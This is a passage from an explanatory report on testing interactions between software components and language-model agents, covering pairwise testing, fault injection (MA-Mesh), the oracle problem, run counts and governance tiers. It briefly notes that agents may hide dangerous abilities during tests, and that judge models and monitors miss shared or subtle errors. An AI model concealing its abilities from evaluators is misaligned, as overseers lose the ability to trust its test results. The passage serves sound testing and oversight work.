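| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | five |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | six |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | six |

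Researchers had planted the faults in the aircraft system. One or two conditions account for 53% to 97% of failures, depending on the system, so pairwise testing is much more worthwhile for some software than for others. According to the guide, pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more.

Later evidence fits the pattern. Of 3,045 publicly reported weaknesses that let an attacker disable a service, 93% needed only one condition to trigger them, and none needed more than three. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives a maximum of six conditions across thousands of failure reports. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, reports that several studies found every known fault by testing combinations of four to six conditions, though such testing is not guaranteed to find all defects.

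The data have two weaknesses as evidence about feature interactions. They count conditions such as "pressure below 10" and "volume above 300", which may both belong to one feature. And investigators could count the conditions only where a report gave enough detail, which was the case for 109 of 342 medical device recalls. Failures with complicated causes are probably harder to describe, so they may be more common among the reports that were left out.

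### What a list of settings leaves out

Amazon's clean-up and its three Enactors were always on. A pairwise test would have included that combination and almost certainly passed, because the race also required one Enactor to fall far behind. Kuhn and colleagues warned in their 2004 paper that the method may work less well for real-time software and for programs that depend on sequences of events.

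Testing for order is the easiest of these gaps to close. The two WordPress add-ons work together if the weather add-on runs first, so a tester who uses that order won't see the fault. The 2010 guide describes *sequence covering arrays*, which apply the same idea to the order of events. Two tests are enough to cover every pair of events in both orders, one running all the events in some order and the other running them in reverse.

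A test can also miss an interaction because it is too short. Mathbot and FrescoBot would pass any joint test that ended before FrescoBot's next visit, which could be two months away. Tests of code can also miss interactions that happen through the physical environment. In the house where an air conditioner, a washing machine and a dryer together set off a sound sensor, the apps would pass a test of their code in every configuration unless the test modeled noise.

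The slowest effects build up over many rounds. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores them through two scenarios, an electricity grid and a social welfare system. In the welfare scenario, as described in Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, many separate assessments accumulate into a lasting score that affects a person's access to services. The study also describes a risk that agents adapt to other agents' output, gradually making information worse across the whole system. These are scenarios rather than observed failures, but they show why a test with one round of interaction can be too short.

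Even when a test runs the right combination for long enough, someone must know what the result should be. Testers call this the *oracle problem*. The simplest approach is to look only for crashes, but that would miss almost every example in this section's first table. For language-model agents, developers often ask another model to judge the result. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A judge model may therefore approve the same mistakes that the agents tend to make.

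### Breaking a part on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault, such as stopping a program or corrupting a message, to see whether the rest of the system keeps working. Cloud companies have long done this. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down running servers at random.

Lee, Kim and Woo (2026), in *MA-Mesh*, applied the idea to teams of language-model agents. They injected three kinds of fault:

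- They terminated agents during a task, each with a probability of 30%.
- They corrupted the instructions of 20% of agents by shuffling the words, deleting 60% of them or replacing 60% with random characters.
- They corrupted the messages from 20% of agents in the same ways.

Every run included at least one affected agent. The table shows results for MetaGPT, a team of agents modelled on a software company, on tasks that involved building desktop applications. The last two columns show results with MA-Mesh, the researchers' own protective layer.

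| Fault | Success rate, MetaGPT | Success rate with MA-Mesh | Affected agents that MA-Mesh identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | – | – |
| Agents terminated | 7% | 67% | 100% |
| Instructions corrupted | 22% | 57% | 88% |
| Messages corrupted | 23% | 59% | 89% |

MA-Mesh attaches a small program, a *proxy*, to each agent. If the agent does not answer in time, the proxy has it replaced. If an answer arrives, a language model checks whether it meets the needs of the agents that depend on it, and the proxy sends unsatisfactory work back with comments. After repeated failures, a separate agent creates a replacement with clearer instructions.

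The fall from 71% to 7% shows how much a team can depend on every member staying available, which a test under normal conditions would not reveal. Lee and colleagues ran most of their experiments with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current teams may cope better with garbled text. They also tried more realistic faults on a cloud testbed, overloading processors and disrupting disks and network connections. In these tests, MA-Mesh identified every affected agent, and success rates were 56% to 61%, compared with 32% to 39% for a team without protection.

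Garbled words are much easier to notice than a fluent summary that omits one fact. In a separate test where a malicious agent wrote misleading content, MA-Mesh identified only 56% to 60% of the agents whose outputs had been altered. The lost discount rule would probably be even harder to detect, since each message looked like normal business writing and nobody was trying to deceive.

Lee and colleagues also assume that the proxies and the replacement agent never fail. But Amazon's outage disabled internal tools that engineers needed for the repair, because those tools could not connect to DynamoDB. A thorough test would therefore break the recovery tools too. It would also include delays, which could have exposed Amazon's race condition. Reid and colleagues list delays and contradictory tool results among the faults to inject.

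### Running the whole system

An interaction can occur even when every part works perfectly, as the heater and the window did. To find such cases, testers have to run all the parts together in a realistic environment.

Reid and colleagues describe an interaction that no test of a single agent could reveal. Thousands of shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance or electricity. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same. One agent changing supplier does no harm, and the cycle appears only when many agents act on the same signal and the sellers react to them.

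Reid and colleagues recommend starting a simulation with a few agents that can take only a few actions, then adding more as the results justify it. Realistic simulation is difficult. Agents and their connections may change after release, and agents adapt to one another, so a simulation that is accurate at release can become misleading later. A simulation also includes only the links its builders put in, such as the heater's effect on the air.

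Run-time monitoring avoids this problem because it observes the real system. It needs a warning sign, access to the relevant records, and a safe response. A program that looked for two bots repeatedly undoing each other's edits on one page could have flagged Mathbot and FrescoBot after a few of FrescoBot's visits, within months rather than years. Wikipedia's public edit history made such a monitor possible. For the heater and window, a monitor would need to detect whether anybody was home.

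A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Amazon had an alarm that pointed to the right cause, but it was one among hundreds. Reid and colleagues expect this problem to get worse with agents, which can act faster than people can review. They suggest planting known errors among the items awaiting reviewers' approval, then measuring how many they catch under a normal workload.

### How many runs are enough

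Language-model agents vary between runs, so testers have to repeat each test. Suppose a team fails in 1% of runs. The chance that n runs all succeed is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, a tester needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

which means 299 runs. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs needs only 29, and one that occurs in 0.1% needs 2,995. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. If the developer installs a new model, the count starts again.

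After Ma and colleagues repaired their restricted-data workflow, the leak did not recur in 20 new runs. By the same arithmetic, a workflow that still failed 14% of the time would produce 20 clean runs about 5% of the time, so their result cannot rule out a failure rate of that size.

Repetition also multiplies the time needed to test combinations. A dangerous pair of settings may appear in only one of the eight configurations for 20 features, so each configuration needs its own 299 runs, or 2,392 in total. At five minutes a run, that is about 200 hours of computing. A failure does not prove that an interaction caused it. To distinguish a team that fails 2% of the time from a lone agent that fails 1% of the time, a tester would need roughly 2,300 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

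### Matching methods to cases

The table lists what somebody must supply before each method can work, and examples that the method would probably have caught.

| Method | What somebody must know in advance | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise testing | the features, their settings and the correct result | screening and forwarding; the key code; the "checkpoint" skills, with repeated runs |
| Model checking | how each part behaves, step by step, and a property to check | screening and forwarding; Mathbot and FrescoBot; Amazon's race |
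| Search-based testing | a simulator and a way to score near-failures | cruise control and sign recognition |
| Fault injection | which faults to cause and what recovery should look like | Amazon's race; the overloaded lease manager |
| Whole-system simulation | the surroundings, including physical links, and how others behave | heater and window; the unapproved discount |
| Run-time monitoring | a warning sign and a safe response | Mathbot and FrescoBot; the nine-day conversation between Ash and Flux |

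These judgements are made with hindsight. Model checking finds Amazon's race condition only if the model matches the current code, and the simulation catches the discount only if somebody compares the final email with the committee's decision.

Every method in the table is subject to the oracle problem, but the methods require different knowledge, so the choice depends on what the developer knows. Pairwise testing is a sensible start for anyone who can switch features on and off, because it doesn't require knowing how they work internally. Fault injection is also worthwhile for any part that waits, retries or deletes things. If third parties can add new parts after release, only monitoring covers the combinations that did not exist during testing.

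### One owner, several owners and the open internet

Most of these methods also require permission to run the parts together. Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers according to the rules that bind all participants, and a tester has fewer options in each successive tier.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation | assemble the whole system, inject faults and read every log |
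| Federated governance | several organisations under a shared agreement | test jointly if the agreement provides for it, or simulate the other agents |
| Open environments | no common authority | test its own agents against imagined and hostile strangers |

Even at the first tier, testing each agent separately is not enough. Reid and colleagues point out that failures between agents often need several rounds of interaction to develop. Testing each agent with a set of questions and answers will not reveal them. But the owner can at least build a copy of the whole system and leave it running.

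Many organisations are still at this tier or below it. In interviews in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that hand out subtasks. Where customer-facing systems did use several agents, often only one was active at a time. But a company can leave this tier without noticing. If a customer sends their own agent to talk to the company's chatbot, the system includes an agent the company cannot inspect or test.

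When several organisations own the agents, none can test the complete system alone. Reid and colleagues propose that the shared agreement require joint tests, in an environment where each organisation can enter its agents without handing them over. Telephone companies faced a similar problem after deregulation, when rivals would not show each other how their features worked. Without joint tests, an organisation can build stand-ins for the other agents, perhaps from copies of its own. The results then depend on how well it guesses how the others build their agents, and copies of one agent may all miss the same problems.

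On the open internet, the other agents may be unknown or hostile. No set of tests can prove that an agent lacks a dangerous ability if the agent has a reason to hide it, though one example can prove that it has the ability. Tests also go out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of similar agents, but six months later faces dozens that compete for the same places and have changed their tactics. Reid and colleagues recommend updating the tests regularly and checking whether the agent's own behaviour has drifted from an earlier baseline.

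The tiers describe who has authority, but that person is not always able to test. A homeowner can switch off every app in the house and a programmer can delete any skill, so both seem to belong to the easiest tier. But strangers wrote the apps and skills, and neither owner is likely to run hundreds of tests before installing another. An app store or the maker of the coding agent may be better placed to test, although they cannot see the layout of the house or the programmer's private skills.
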